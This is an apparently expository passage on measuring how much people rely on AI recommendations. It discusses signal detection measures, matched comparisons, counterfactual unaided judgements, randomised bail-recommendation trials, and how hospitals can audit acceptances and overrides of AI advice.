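The best threshold depends on how often the AI is right and how bad each kind of mistake is, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. It also covers a practical problem with calculating z, which is infinite when *F* is zero, as it is for a person who accepts none of four incorrect recommendations. The usual correction adds one half to the number accepted and one to the number of incorrect recommendations, so *F* becomes 0.5/5, or 10 percent. With so few incorrect recommendations per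 person, the correction can strongly affect the result.

Signal detection measures still require matching. If the users in the opening example also accept 90 percent of correct recommendations, their *d′* is 1.81 with the tool that makes mostly obvious errors and 1.03 with the other. Their *c* is −0.38 with the first tool and −0.77 with the second. Both differences look like a change in the users, but only the errors differ.

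Studies also apply the same formulas to different decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They counted a hit when someone recognised a theme that was present, whatever the AI had recommended. Participants who saw the AI's recommendations were about as accurate and as good at discriminating as those without AI, but they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their *c* was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 if the AI also gave explanations. These figures measure willingness to say "present", so they can't be compared with measures of willingness to accept advice.

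Participants without AI were already strongly inclined to say "absent" (their *c* was about 1.16), so whether this shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was harmful depends on how serious each of the two errors is. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task did not predict *c*. That conclusion requires evidence that the AI's recommendations shifted *c* equally for people with more and less knowledge.

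### Used cars and persuasive explanations

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an experiment with unusually careful matching. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI had assessed each car three times, from the photographs, from the specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and the researchers randomly assigned people to also see the two separate assessments, an explanation, both or neither. Each participant judged 16 cars from a pool of 64, and the AI was right about 75 percent of them, whether or not its separate assessments agreed.

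The table divides the same participants in two ways. The signal detection measures are calculated from the published rates.

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
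| Separate assessments too | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |

People overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), but explanations increased their acceptance of correct advice. In a signal detection analysis, the change in *c* was about twice its standard error, which suggests that explanations mainly made people more willing to accept advice. Discrimination rose by 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the decisions were independent, so there is no good evidence that people became better at telling right from wrong advice. Someone who saw only the override rates could miss the effect on reliance, or could mistake the higher acceptance of correct advice for better recognition of it.

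The separate assessments had an even clearer effect of this kind. They barely changed discrimination but made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, though only when the two assessments agreed. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases.

Greater willingness to accept the AI's recommendations was still useful here. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of *c* is the natural logarithm of the odds that the AI is wrong, divided by *d′*. With odds of 1 to 3 and a *d′* of 0.3, that is −3.7, which means accepting practically everything. Participants would then have been right 75 percent of the time, whereas the four groups were right between 62 and 67 percent of the time. They relied on the AI too little even though they accepted about 60 percent of its errors. However, they received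 no feedback showing how accurate it was.

These *d′* values also partly reflect how well people price cars, because the experiment recorded only final decisions. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 60 percent of the time would match 60 percent of its correct verdicts and 40 percent of its incorrect ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.51.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

The class-imbalance experiment in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows why matching AI models on accuracy isn't enough. In it, 46 people used a balanced and a skewed model in random order. The researchers kept only 5 percent of the cold and influenza cases in the skewed model's training data, so dengue fever dominated. On test cases, the skewed model was 73.2 percent accurate and the balanced one 81.9 percent. To remove that difference, the researchers showed each participant 30 correct and 30 incorrect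 predictions from each model.

People abandoned fewer of their correct diagnoses after incorrect advice from the skewed model (25 percent) than from the balanced model (42 percent). But when they were wrong, they also adopted correct advice from the skewed model far less often (12 percent, compared with 55 percent). If every abandoned diagnosis counts as an acceptance, *d′* is 0.33 for the balanced model and −0.50 for the skewed one.

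The researchers attribute the difference to how the models' errors were distributed, since the people and the visible accuracy were the same. This is plausible because the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, so a model that kept diagnosing it would have looked wrong even when it was right. However, the two models' predictions were about different patients, so the cases may also have differed in difficulty. Showing everyone the same patients with both models' advice would have helped separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the errors.

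### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, kept the errors the same and varied what people knew about them. In three experiments, participants classified tissue images as healthy or diseased according to which of two cell colours was more common. The AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten. All ten had a 60:40 split between the colours, which made them harder than most but still easy enough to judge by eye. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake on these ten images meant that the participant had accepted an incorrect recommendation.

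| Experiment | What participants read | Incorrect recommendations accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: 175 students | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2: 198 people online | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3: 243 people online | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |

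The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions, one in which the AI raised false alarms and one in which it missed disease. The third experiment had a group without AI advice, which misclassified only 4 percent of the same images. Nearly all the acceptances of incorrect advice were therefore avoidable, so a lower rate was an improvement. In the first experiment, the warning lowered the rate without making people reject noticeably more of the correct advice.

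Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's error rate is better than emphasising its accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the 7-point difference between the two wordings is only slightly larger than its standard error. The evidence that a warning is better than no warning is stronger but uneven. The warning reduced acceptance by about 12 points in the second experiment and 3 in the third, with standard errors of about 5 and 6. The two results are compatible, and weighting them by their precision gives a reduction of about 9 points.

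Comparing groups across the experiments would give a different answer, because people who read the warning in the third experiment accepted slightly more errors than people who hadn't read it in the second. The groups that read the warning differed by 15 points between the two experiments, even though the task, the warning, the AI's errors and the recruitment website were the same. The third experiment added a note that the AI might be switched on or off, and it drew a new sample of people, but nobody knows whether either explains the difference. Rates at two hospitals using the same warning could differ by as much.

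### Ways to match

The most reliable way to compare two rates is to give everyone the same cases with the same recommendations and to assign people to the conditions at random. On average, random assignment balances skill, motivation and all their other traits, including unmeasured ones. But with 50 or 60 people in a group, as in the first warning experiment, one group can still be more cautious by chance.

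More participants can't make up for a narrow set of errors. The used-car experiment had only 16 cars that the AI got wrong, and the warning experiments used one kind of error throughout, so the results may not extend to other errors. Accepted-incorrect rates are also hard to compare between two different tools, because the tools will make different mistakes on the same cases. Researchers could keep only the cases that both tools get wrong in the same way, but those are likely to be unusually difficult.

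Random assignment also supports only comparisons between the conditions that were randomly assigned. In the used-car experiment, people overrode more errors when the AI's separate assessments disagreed than when they agreed. But so did participants who never saw those assessments. They overrode 46.2 percent of errors when the assessments disagreed and 37.5 percent when they agreed. The difference may come from the cars themselves, or from chance, since each figure depends on eight cars.

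In a crossed design, the same people work under both conditions, so lasting differences between people cancel out. The colonoscopy experiment used this design, but all the endoscopists worked without the AI's diagnosis first, so any effect of practice or memory is mixed with the effect of the AI. If half of the participants started with each condition, the effect of practice would cancel out, provided that practice helped both halves equally.

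It wouldn't deal with habits that people learn from the AI. Vicente and Matute switched the AI off after 60 images and gave participants 25 more. People who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24 percent of images of the kind it had got wrong, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. In the class-imbalance experiment, participants using the skewed model increasingly chose dengue, even in the answers they gave before seeing its advice. Those who used it first may have carried the habit over to the balanced model. The random order spread this effect over both conditions but did not remove it.

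Researchers can also adjust for people and cases statistically. A common model is

log-odds of accepting = baseline + condition + person + case

where the person term represents how readily that person accepts advice, and the case term how readily people accept it on that case. The model makes it possible to compare groups that saw overlapping but not identical sets of cases.

The used-car researchers fitted a model of this form to whether each decision was correct. They found almost no variation between people but a great deal between cars, which had a standard deviation of 0.93 in log-odds. If people judge a typical car correctly 65 percent of the time, they would judge a car one standard deviation harder correctly about 42 percent of the time, and a car one standard deviation easier about 82 percent. Two audits that used different cases could therefore differ by far more than the effect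 of any interface in this study. People may still have differed in how willing they were to accept advice. Someone who accepts readily is right more often when the AI is right and wrong more often when it is wrong, and these effects partly cancel in a model of correctness. Comparing accepted-incorrect rates therefore requires a model of acceptance itself.

Such a model can't separate the effect of a tool from the effects of its errors if each error occurs with only one tool. It also can't adjust for unrecorded differences between the conditions, such as one team working mostly at night.

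An organisation with only its ordinary records can match episodes across the groups by type of case, kind of error, the person's experience, workload and model version. Alternatively, it can calculate a rate for each kind of error and apply the same mix of errors to both groups. With equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, both tools in the opening example have a rate of 45 percent, which correctly shows that their users behave alike. Whoever labels the errors as obvious or subtle shouldn't know which ones people accepted, or they may call an error subtle because someone accepted it.

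Matching on records is the most likely to miss differences between the cases being compared. The records may not show why a patient went to a particular doctor, or what the doctor noticed in the room. An auditor can still work out how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain a gap in rates. If people accept 20 percent of obvious errors and 70 percent of subtle ones, every 10-point increase in the share of subtle errors raises the accepted-incorrect rate by 5 points. If the labels missed a 20-point difference in that share between two wards, the wards' rates could differ by 10 points with no difference in behaviour.

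## How can we know what people would have decided without the AI?

Even a well-matched accepted-incorrect rate doesn't show how many errors the AI caused, because people also make mistakes without it. Suppose a wrist-fracture tool misreads 100 X-rays and emergency doctors accept 45 of the wrong readings. If the doctors would have misread 30 of the 100 without the tool, the advice added 15 errors. If they would have misread 50, they did better with wrong advice than with none, perhaps because the advice made them look again.

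An accepted wrong recommendation is therefore evidence of harm only if the person would otherwise have decided better. For the cases that the AI got wrong,

added errors = errors with the advice − errors without it

This is only a net figure. In the first example, the tool may have turned 15 right readings into wrong ones and changed nothing else. Or it may have caused all 45 errors but also helped doctors correctly read the 30 X-rays they would have misread alone. The totals fit any number of harmful acceptances between 15 and 45.

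### Automation bias or harder cases?

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Ten of the clinicians had not finished their medical training. Each clinician read the notes from four real cases. For two of the cases, software called ADIS highlighted sentences describing autism-related behaviour and suggested a diagnosis.

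| | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's suggestion was right | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| AI's suggestion was wrong | 4 of 10 | 40.0% |
| No AI | 28 of 42 | 66.7% |

The gap between 62.5 and 40.0 percent, which Leroy and colleagues call characteristic of automation bias, compares decisions about different children. The software was wrong about only two of the eight, River and Obany. If their notes were harder to interpret, clinicians would have done worse on them even without the AI. Even if every decision was independent, the gap has a standard error of about 18 points, so it could also be due to chance.

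The unaided accuracy of 66.7 percent covers all eight children, so it doesn't show what clinicians would have decided about River and Obany without the AI. Of these two children, Leroy and colleagues report unaided decisions only for River. Three of six clinicians were right about River without the AI, and two of six were right with it. River's notes also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism.

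We can work out the range for Obany. The researchers divided the clinicians into four groups, and the published counts imply that five clinicians judged Obany unaided. The table shows what different results for those five would mean.

| Right about Obany without AI | Unaided accuracy, River and Obany | Unaided accuracy, other six children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 27% | 81% | 53 points |
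| 2 of 5 | 45% | 74% | 29 points |
| 3 of 5 | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| 5 of 5 | 73% | 65% | −8 points |

With the AI, the gap was 22.5 points. If at most two of the five were right about Obany, the gap was larger without the AI, so harder cases could explain all 22.5 points. If all five were right, difficulty explains none of the gap. In every row, unaided clinicians also scored higher on the other six children than the 62.5 percent clinicians scored with correct suggestions, so there is no sign that correct suggestions helped overall.

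The best evidence of automation bias comes from the trainees, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion about them or the fully trained clinicians. When the AI was wrong, trainees were wrong in all four decisions, whereas trained clinicians were right in four of six. Difficulty alone could explain this only if it affected trainees much more. Three of four trainees were right about River without the AI, and neither of the two who used it was. Among trained clinicians, neither of the two who worked without the AI was right about River, but two of the four who used it were. Clinicians could also move a slider that set how strictly the software labelled behaviour. This could change the AI's suggestion, so some may not have ended up with the wrong suggestion that the table assigns to them.

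### Getting an unaided judgement

Researchers can ask people to answer before they see the advice, ask them to judge the same case again after a delay, or show the advice only on randomly chosen cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used all three designs in the chest X-ray experiment behind the Collab-CXR data (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Asking people to answer first is easy and shows, for every case, what they decided before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. But it can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A radiologist who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, or may have examined the image more carefully than someone who sees the AI's answer at once. In the re-arrest experiment, however, people who answered first ended up closer to the AI's estimates. If a hospital's software normally displays the AI's answer straight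 away, a trial that asks for a first answer tests a different way of working from the one the hospital uses.

The aided answer also always comes second, so it benefits from a second look and from practice. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of order on diagnostic quality, but radiologists became faster as they got used to the interface. Comparing their early unaided times with their later aided times would have attributed some of that speedup to the AI.

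A delay between the two readings reduces the influence of the first answer if people forget it. Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks before showing a radiologist the same patient again. A longer delay makes forgetting more likely, but it also leaves more time for people's skills or standards to change. People also contradict themselves when nothing has changed, as the clinicians in the ear-image study did.

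Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this design with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert abandoned a correct first estimate after inaccurate advice, similar to the 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical studies. But nobody read the images twice without the AI, so the 7 percent includes any correct estimates that experts would have changed to wrong ones even without the advice.

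Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, which they interpret as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. But the AI's estimate could get that weight without influencing anyone. Suppose the first estimate and the AI's estimate each equal the true percentage plus an independent error of the same typical size. A second unaided estimate would also be close to the truth, so it would be equally related to both. The model would then give them equal weights, unless it accounted for the true percentage. The experts' accuracy improved with the AI, which suggests it had some influence, but we can't tell how much from the weight alone.

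Randomizing which cases come with advice avoids asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice or to judge the same case twice. In one of their designs, Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work with and without AI predictions, in random order, on different patients. Across the whole experiment, the predictions did not improve average diagnostic quality, although they were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Quality improved when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain. The researchers could measure these average effects without knowing what any particular radiologist would have said unaided about a patient.

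However, random provision can't identify which accepted recommendations did harm. In the wrist example, it gives the two error totals, 45 and 30, but not how many correct readings became wrong. People may also carry habits from aided cases into unaided ones, as they did with the model that over-diagnosed dengue.

Assigning some people to work with the AI and others without it prevents this carry-over. But people differ in skill, which makes the comparison noisier, so it needs more participants. Agarwal and colleagues thought hiring enough radiologists at market rates would be impractical unless the effect was very large. They instead combined their designs, using all the data to estimate the AI's average effect and only the repeated cases to study how individual radiologists changed their minds.

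### When the decision hides the right answer

In these experiments, researchers had a reference answer for every case. In a court, the judge's decision determines which answers anyone can learn, which is called the selective labels problem. After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The court can later see whether a person released on a signature bond was arrested for a new crime, but nobody can see what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

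Suppose a judge gives signature bonds to 70 of 100 people and demands cash bail from the other 30. Of the 70, 12 commit new crimes. If all 100 had received signature bonds, between 12 and 42 of them could have committed new crimes. The judge may have demanded cash bail needlessly from anywhere between none and all of the 30.

This problem especially affects the accepted-incorrect rate. If a tool recommends cash bail and the judge agrees, the record can't show that the recommendation was wrong. The error becomes visible only if the judge rejects the recommendation and the person then stays out of trouble. The judge will therefore have accepted none of the tool's visible errors of this kind, however many people faced cash bail needlessly. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide against a biopsy, because they never get a laboratory result.

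### Measuring a change in errors that nobody can see

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can get around part of this problem. The tool makes a recommendation in every case, but chance determines whether the judge sees it. The judge always makes the decision.

They count two kinds of error. A false negative occurs when someone released on a signature bond commits a new crime, and a false positive occurs when someone is given cash bail but would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. Suppose a trial produces these results.

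| Per 1,000 people | Judge alone | Judge shown the tool | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, new crime | 120 | 125 | +5 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 580 | 595 | +15 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 | −20 |

The court can count the false negatives directly, and there are five more when the judge sees the tool. It can't observe the false positives, but because the two groups were assigned at random, they should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. In the second group, 15 more of these people received a signature bond, so 15 fewer must have faced cash bail. The tool therefore prevented 15 false positives and added five false negatives, although the court can't identify any individual who faced cash bail needlessly.

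In general, if FN, FP and TN are the shares of false negatives, false positives and correct signature bonds,

FP(shown) − FP(alone) = TN(alone) − TN(shown)

change in loss = FN(shown) − FN(alone) + *ℓ* × [TN(alone) − TN(shown)]

where *ℓ* is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. In the example the change is 5 − 15*ℓ*, so showing the tool is an improvement if *ℓ* is above one third. The 2025 article prints the right-hand side of the first equation with its sign reversed, but its theorem and the 2024 version have it right.

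Apart from sampling error, the trial identifies the exact difference in errors between the two ways of deciding, but not the total number of errors under either one. In the example, the judge alone could have made anywhere from 15 to 295 false positives.

The same calculation can measure the harm from wrong advice when it is limited to cases in which the tool recommends cash bail. If fewer harmless people receive signature bonds when the judge sees that recommendation, the drop equals the number of extra wrong recommendations the judge accepted because they were shown.

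The method requires random provision and a single-blind trial, in which the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation. If a judge told someone that the tool had rated them dangerous, this might change how they behaved after release, whatever the decision. The method also assumes that seeing the tool's recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. Still, a judge who sees the tool's recommendations in half of all cases might learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the rest, which would make the two groups of cases look too similar.

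### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on their age and criminal history. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The counts in their fuller 2024 version show how the recommendation affected decisions.

| | Judge not shown the tool | Judge shown the tool |
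| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge "goes against" the tool in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. That figure comes from cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation, so it measures ordinary disagreement, not overriding. When the judge saw the recommendation, disagreement fell to 24.5 percent. This drop of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is the evidence that the judge relied on the tool. An auditor with records only of cases in which the judge saw the recommendation would find 75.5 percent agreement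 and could easily miss that about 70 points of it would have occurred without the recommendation.

Showing the judge the tool's recommendations did not significantly change the rate of misclassification, false negatives or false positives. A large change was unlikely. If seeing a recommendation never pushed the judge *away* from it, the tool changed only 5.6 percent of decisions, so the misclassification rate could have moved by at most 5.6 points. The results were similar for cases where the tool recommended cash bail. In those cases, the judge imposed cash bail more often when shown the recommendation, but the trial could not establish whether the additional cash bail was needed.

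The trial gives less precise information about how the tool would have done by itself, because the tool never made the final decision. When the tool and the judge agreed, they made the same errors, so these cases cancel out of the comparison. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome shows which was right. The uncertainty comes from cases where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash bail.

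Among the cases in which the judge did not see the tool's advice, 9.4 percent were ones where the judge demanded cash bail and the tool recommended release without it. If all of these people would have committed new crimes after such a release, these cases add 9.4 points to the tool's error rate relative to the judge's. If none would have, they subtract 9.4 points. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie in a range almost 19 points wide. In the other half of the trial, the judge saw the tool's advice and demanded cash bail against it in only 7.4 percent of cases, which narrows the range to about 15 points or less.

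Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the tool alone would have produced more false positives than the judge. They conclude that the tool was less accurate, but for new crimes overall this depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. The judge was clearly better only if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and with equal weights the comparison was inconclusive. For new *violent* crimes, the threshold in the 2024 version is 0.35, so the judge was better even with equal weights.

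The data were interim and covered about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow, because it depends only on what the person would do if released on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime whichever decision the judge made, cash bail counts as correct even though it wouldn't prevent the crime.

### When judges are assigned almost at random

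Many courts show the recommendation in every case, which rules out a trial that withholds it in some cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) instead used how a large mid-Atlantic city assigned bail judges. Judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. The data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

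The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest predicted risk. This separates skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for releasing more or fewer people. But some of the defendants the algorithm would have released had been jailed, so their outcomes were missing.

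Near-random assignment helps fill this gap because all the judges saw similar defendants. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would show the rate for the whole population. Angelova and colleagues estimated this rate without needing such a judge. They plotted misconduct against release rates for the 62 judges, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, which gave an estimate of 14.7 percent. They repeated the procedure for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at lower release rates.

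They estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. By the expected-performance standard, most of these judges relied on the algorithm too little. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked. These judges did not override it significantly more or less often than their colleagues, so counting overrides would not have identified them.

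Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This is less certain, because the standard error is 14 points and the average misconduct rate among released defendants (15.9 percent) was only 1.2 points above the estimated rate if everyone were released, which has a standard error of 1.0 points.

Much depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so the line often didn't have to go far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. If they hadn't used the random assignment, the missing outcomes would have allowed that share to be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

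The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who keeps a low-risk parent out of jail for the family's sake may look like a poor predictor. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost.

These findings are compatible with those from Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a different tool at its own threshold, which was harsher than the judge's, and much of its disadvantage came from recommending cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues removed that disadvantage by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if its designers set the threshold badly.

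Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm alone, not with judges who had never seen its recommendations. The judges might have done even worse without the recommendations, which did seem to influence them, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, comes closer to comparing decisions made with and without the AI, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. A judge might therefore follow a recommendation without believing that the algorithm predicts crime any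 better.

Pressure on judges can also change how often they follow the same tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon went back to following them at the usual rate. Misconduct rates barely changed. If a court had introduced its tool shortly before an election, a before-and-after comparison of decisions would have mixed the tool's effect with the campaign's.

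## How is reliance audited in a working organisation?

After using the wrist-fracture tool for a year, a hospital has records of 20,000 X-rays. It can't rerun the year without the tool, but a few senior doctors can review some of the records to estimate how often the hospital's doctors accepted the tool's errors and how often they rejected its correct answers. Obvious shortcuts, such as reviewing only the overrides, can give badly wrong figures.

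In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish correcting a single AI output before it does harm from monitoring many cases in order to change the system or the way people work with it. An audit of reliance is a form of this monitoring. In their radiology example, a senior radiologist audits decisions while clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance.

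The audit has six steps.

1. Fix the decision under audit and the standard for judging whether following the tool was warranted.
2. Check what the logs record.
3. Draw random samples of both acceptances and overrides.
4. Have reviewers set the reference answer without seeing the recommendation or the final decision.
5. Weight the results back to the full caseload.
6. Report the rates with their uncertainty, including how much they vary by reviewer and by case.

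The first step, choosing a standard, determines what evidence the hospital has to collect in the later steps. The expected-performance standard requires a reference answer and an estimate of how often the tool and the doctors are right on similar cases. The process standard requires evidence that the doctor opened both views of the wrist. The hospital should choose the standard before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that makes its doctors look best.

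### What the logs record

Many logs show only that people used a tool. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes a way to measure companies' use of AI from such logs. Its format records each use and whether the task succeeded, but not whether a person accepted the AI's work, overrode it or passed it to someone else. The paper acknowledges that these missing details are crucial when people are supposed to review the output. An auditor using these records couldn't tell whether people had reviewed the work carefully or approved it without checking.

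Even a log of acceptances and overrides can be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined an emergency department in Seoul where software warned doctors about drug doses, allergies and similar risks. The log counted a warning as accepted if the doctor then cancelled the order, but when Park and colleagues checked the patients' records, they found that many doctors had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. The software applied fixed rules, but auditors face the same problem with AI.

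They reviewed 200 warnings logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. By their count, doctors had overridden 355 of the 382, or 92.9 percent, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances (85 percent) were actually overrides. An earlier study of the same hospital, which used only the logs, had put the override rate at 61.9 percent. Part of the increase may come from a change in the software's rules and from the choice of 20 frequently overridden warnings.

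The log also has to record what the person saw. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment, using a risk score from 1 to 20. For over a year, a technical fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. They needed the county's record of the displayed scores, because nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards. An auditor with only the recalculated scores would have judged some workers' decisions against scores they never saw.

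Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases with the label, and 57 percent of the cases given the label by mistake. The second figure is a kind of accepted-incorrect rate, but much of it probably doesn't reflect reliance, because workers investigated about 45 percent of all cases both before and after the county introduced the tool.

There is better evidence that workers noticed when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. The workers could have noticed these errors from the underlying family records, which they could still look up.

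### Sampling the acceptances

Suppose the wrist tool is right on 95 percent of the hospital's 20,000 X-rays, and doctors accept 97 percent of its correct recommendations and 30 percent of its incorrect ones.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor accepted | 18,430 | 300 | 18,730 |
| Doctor overrode | 570 | 700 | 1,270 |

An audit of overrides alone can't show how many wrong recommendations people accepted, though overrides are an attractive place to start because there are few of them and each one marks a disagreement. An auditor who reviewed every override would find the 700 wrong recommendations that people caught, but none of the 300 they accepted.

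Researchers often review only the cases where the AI and the human reader disagreed, because this saves work. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that experts in the LungIMPACT trial reviewed 94 percent of these disagreements, or 26,505 chest X-rays. Such a review shows who was right when the two differed, but it can't find a tumour that both missed.

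Reviewing equal numbers of acceptances and overrides is better, but only if the results are weighted. Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 of each. It should find about 16 wrong recommendations among the acceptances and 551 among the overrides. Without weights, the accepted-incorrect rate appears to be 16 out of 567, or 3 percent. But each acceptance in the sample represents 18.73 in the full caseload, and each override only 1.27. Applying these weights recovers the 300 accepted and 700 overridden errors, and the true rate of 30 percent.

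The equal split also has a margin of error of about 10 points, slightly worse than the 9 points from a simple random sample of 2,000 episodes, because most of the uncertainty comes from those 16 accepted errors. Sampling about 1,800 acceptances and 200 overrides would reduce the margin to 8 points.

The study by Park and colleagues needed weights for a second reason. They sampled up to ten overridden and ten accepted warnings for each drug, regardless of how often that drug set off warnings. Sodium bicarbonate had set off 2,125 warnings and the antibiotic ampicillin/sulbactam 271, but the sample contained 20 of the first and 19 of the second. Their percentages therefore describe the sample better than the department's workload.

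An auditor may also want to review cases that drew complaints or seem especially dangerous. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, an audit of AI-written X-ray reports, shows how to keep these cases from distorting the results. Its reviewers judged 70 randomly chosen cases and 20 targeted ones, and the main percentages cover only the random cases.

### Setting the reference answer blind

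An auditor who sees the tool's answer may rely on it too. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists on whether an examination showed a fracture rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they had the AI's help. They may have agreed more because they were right more often, or because the same advice had swayed them all. If auditors also saw the AI's answers, they would tend to miss the same errors as the doctors, and their close agreement would look reassuring.

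The reviewers shouldn't see the doctor's decision either, since they may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Someone has to remove both from the file, including any mention of the tool in the doctor's notes.

*International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* used a common procedure in which two readers judged each X-ray without seeing the AI's output or each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements. The readers also had no access to the patient's history or earlier reports. That is reasonable for testing software that receives only the image, but it would be a mistake in an audit of doctors. A doctor who knew exactly where the patient's wrist hurt may have had good reason to overrule the tool, and a reviewer without that information couldn't tell.

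Reviewers can read the file a second time, seeing the recommendation but not the doctor's decision or any later scan, and judge whether a competent doctor should have followed the tool. In the audit of AI-written reports, reviewers similarly judged each report alone before comparing it with the reference. Recording the first answers before revealing anything prevents reviewers from changing them unnoticed.

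### How many episodes are enough?

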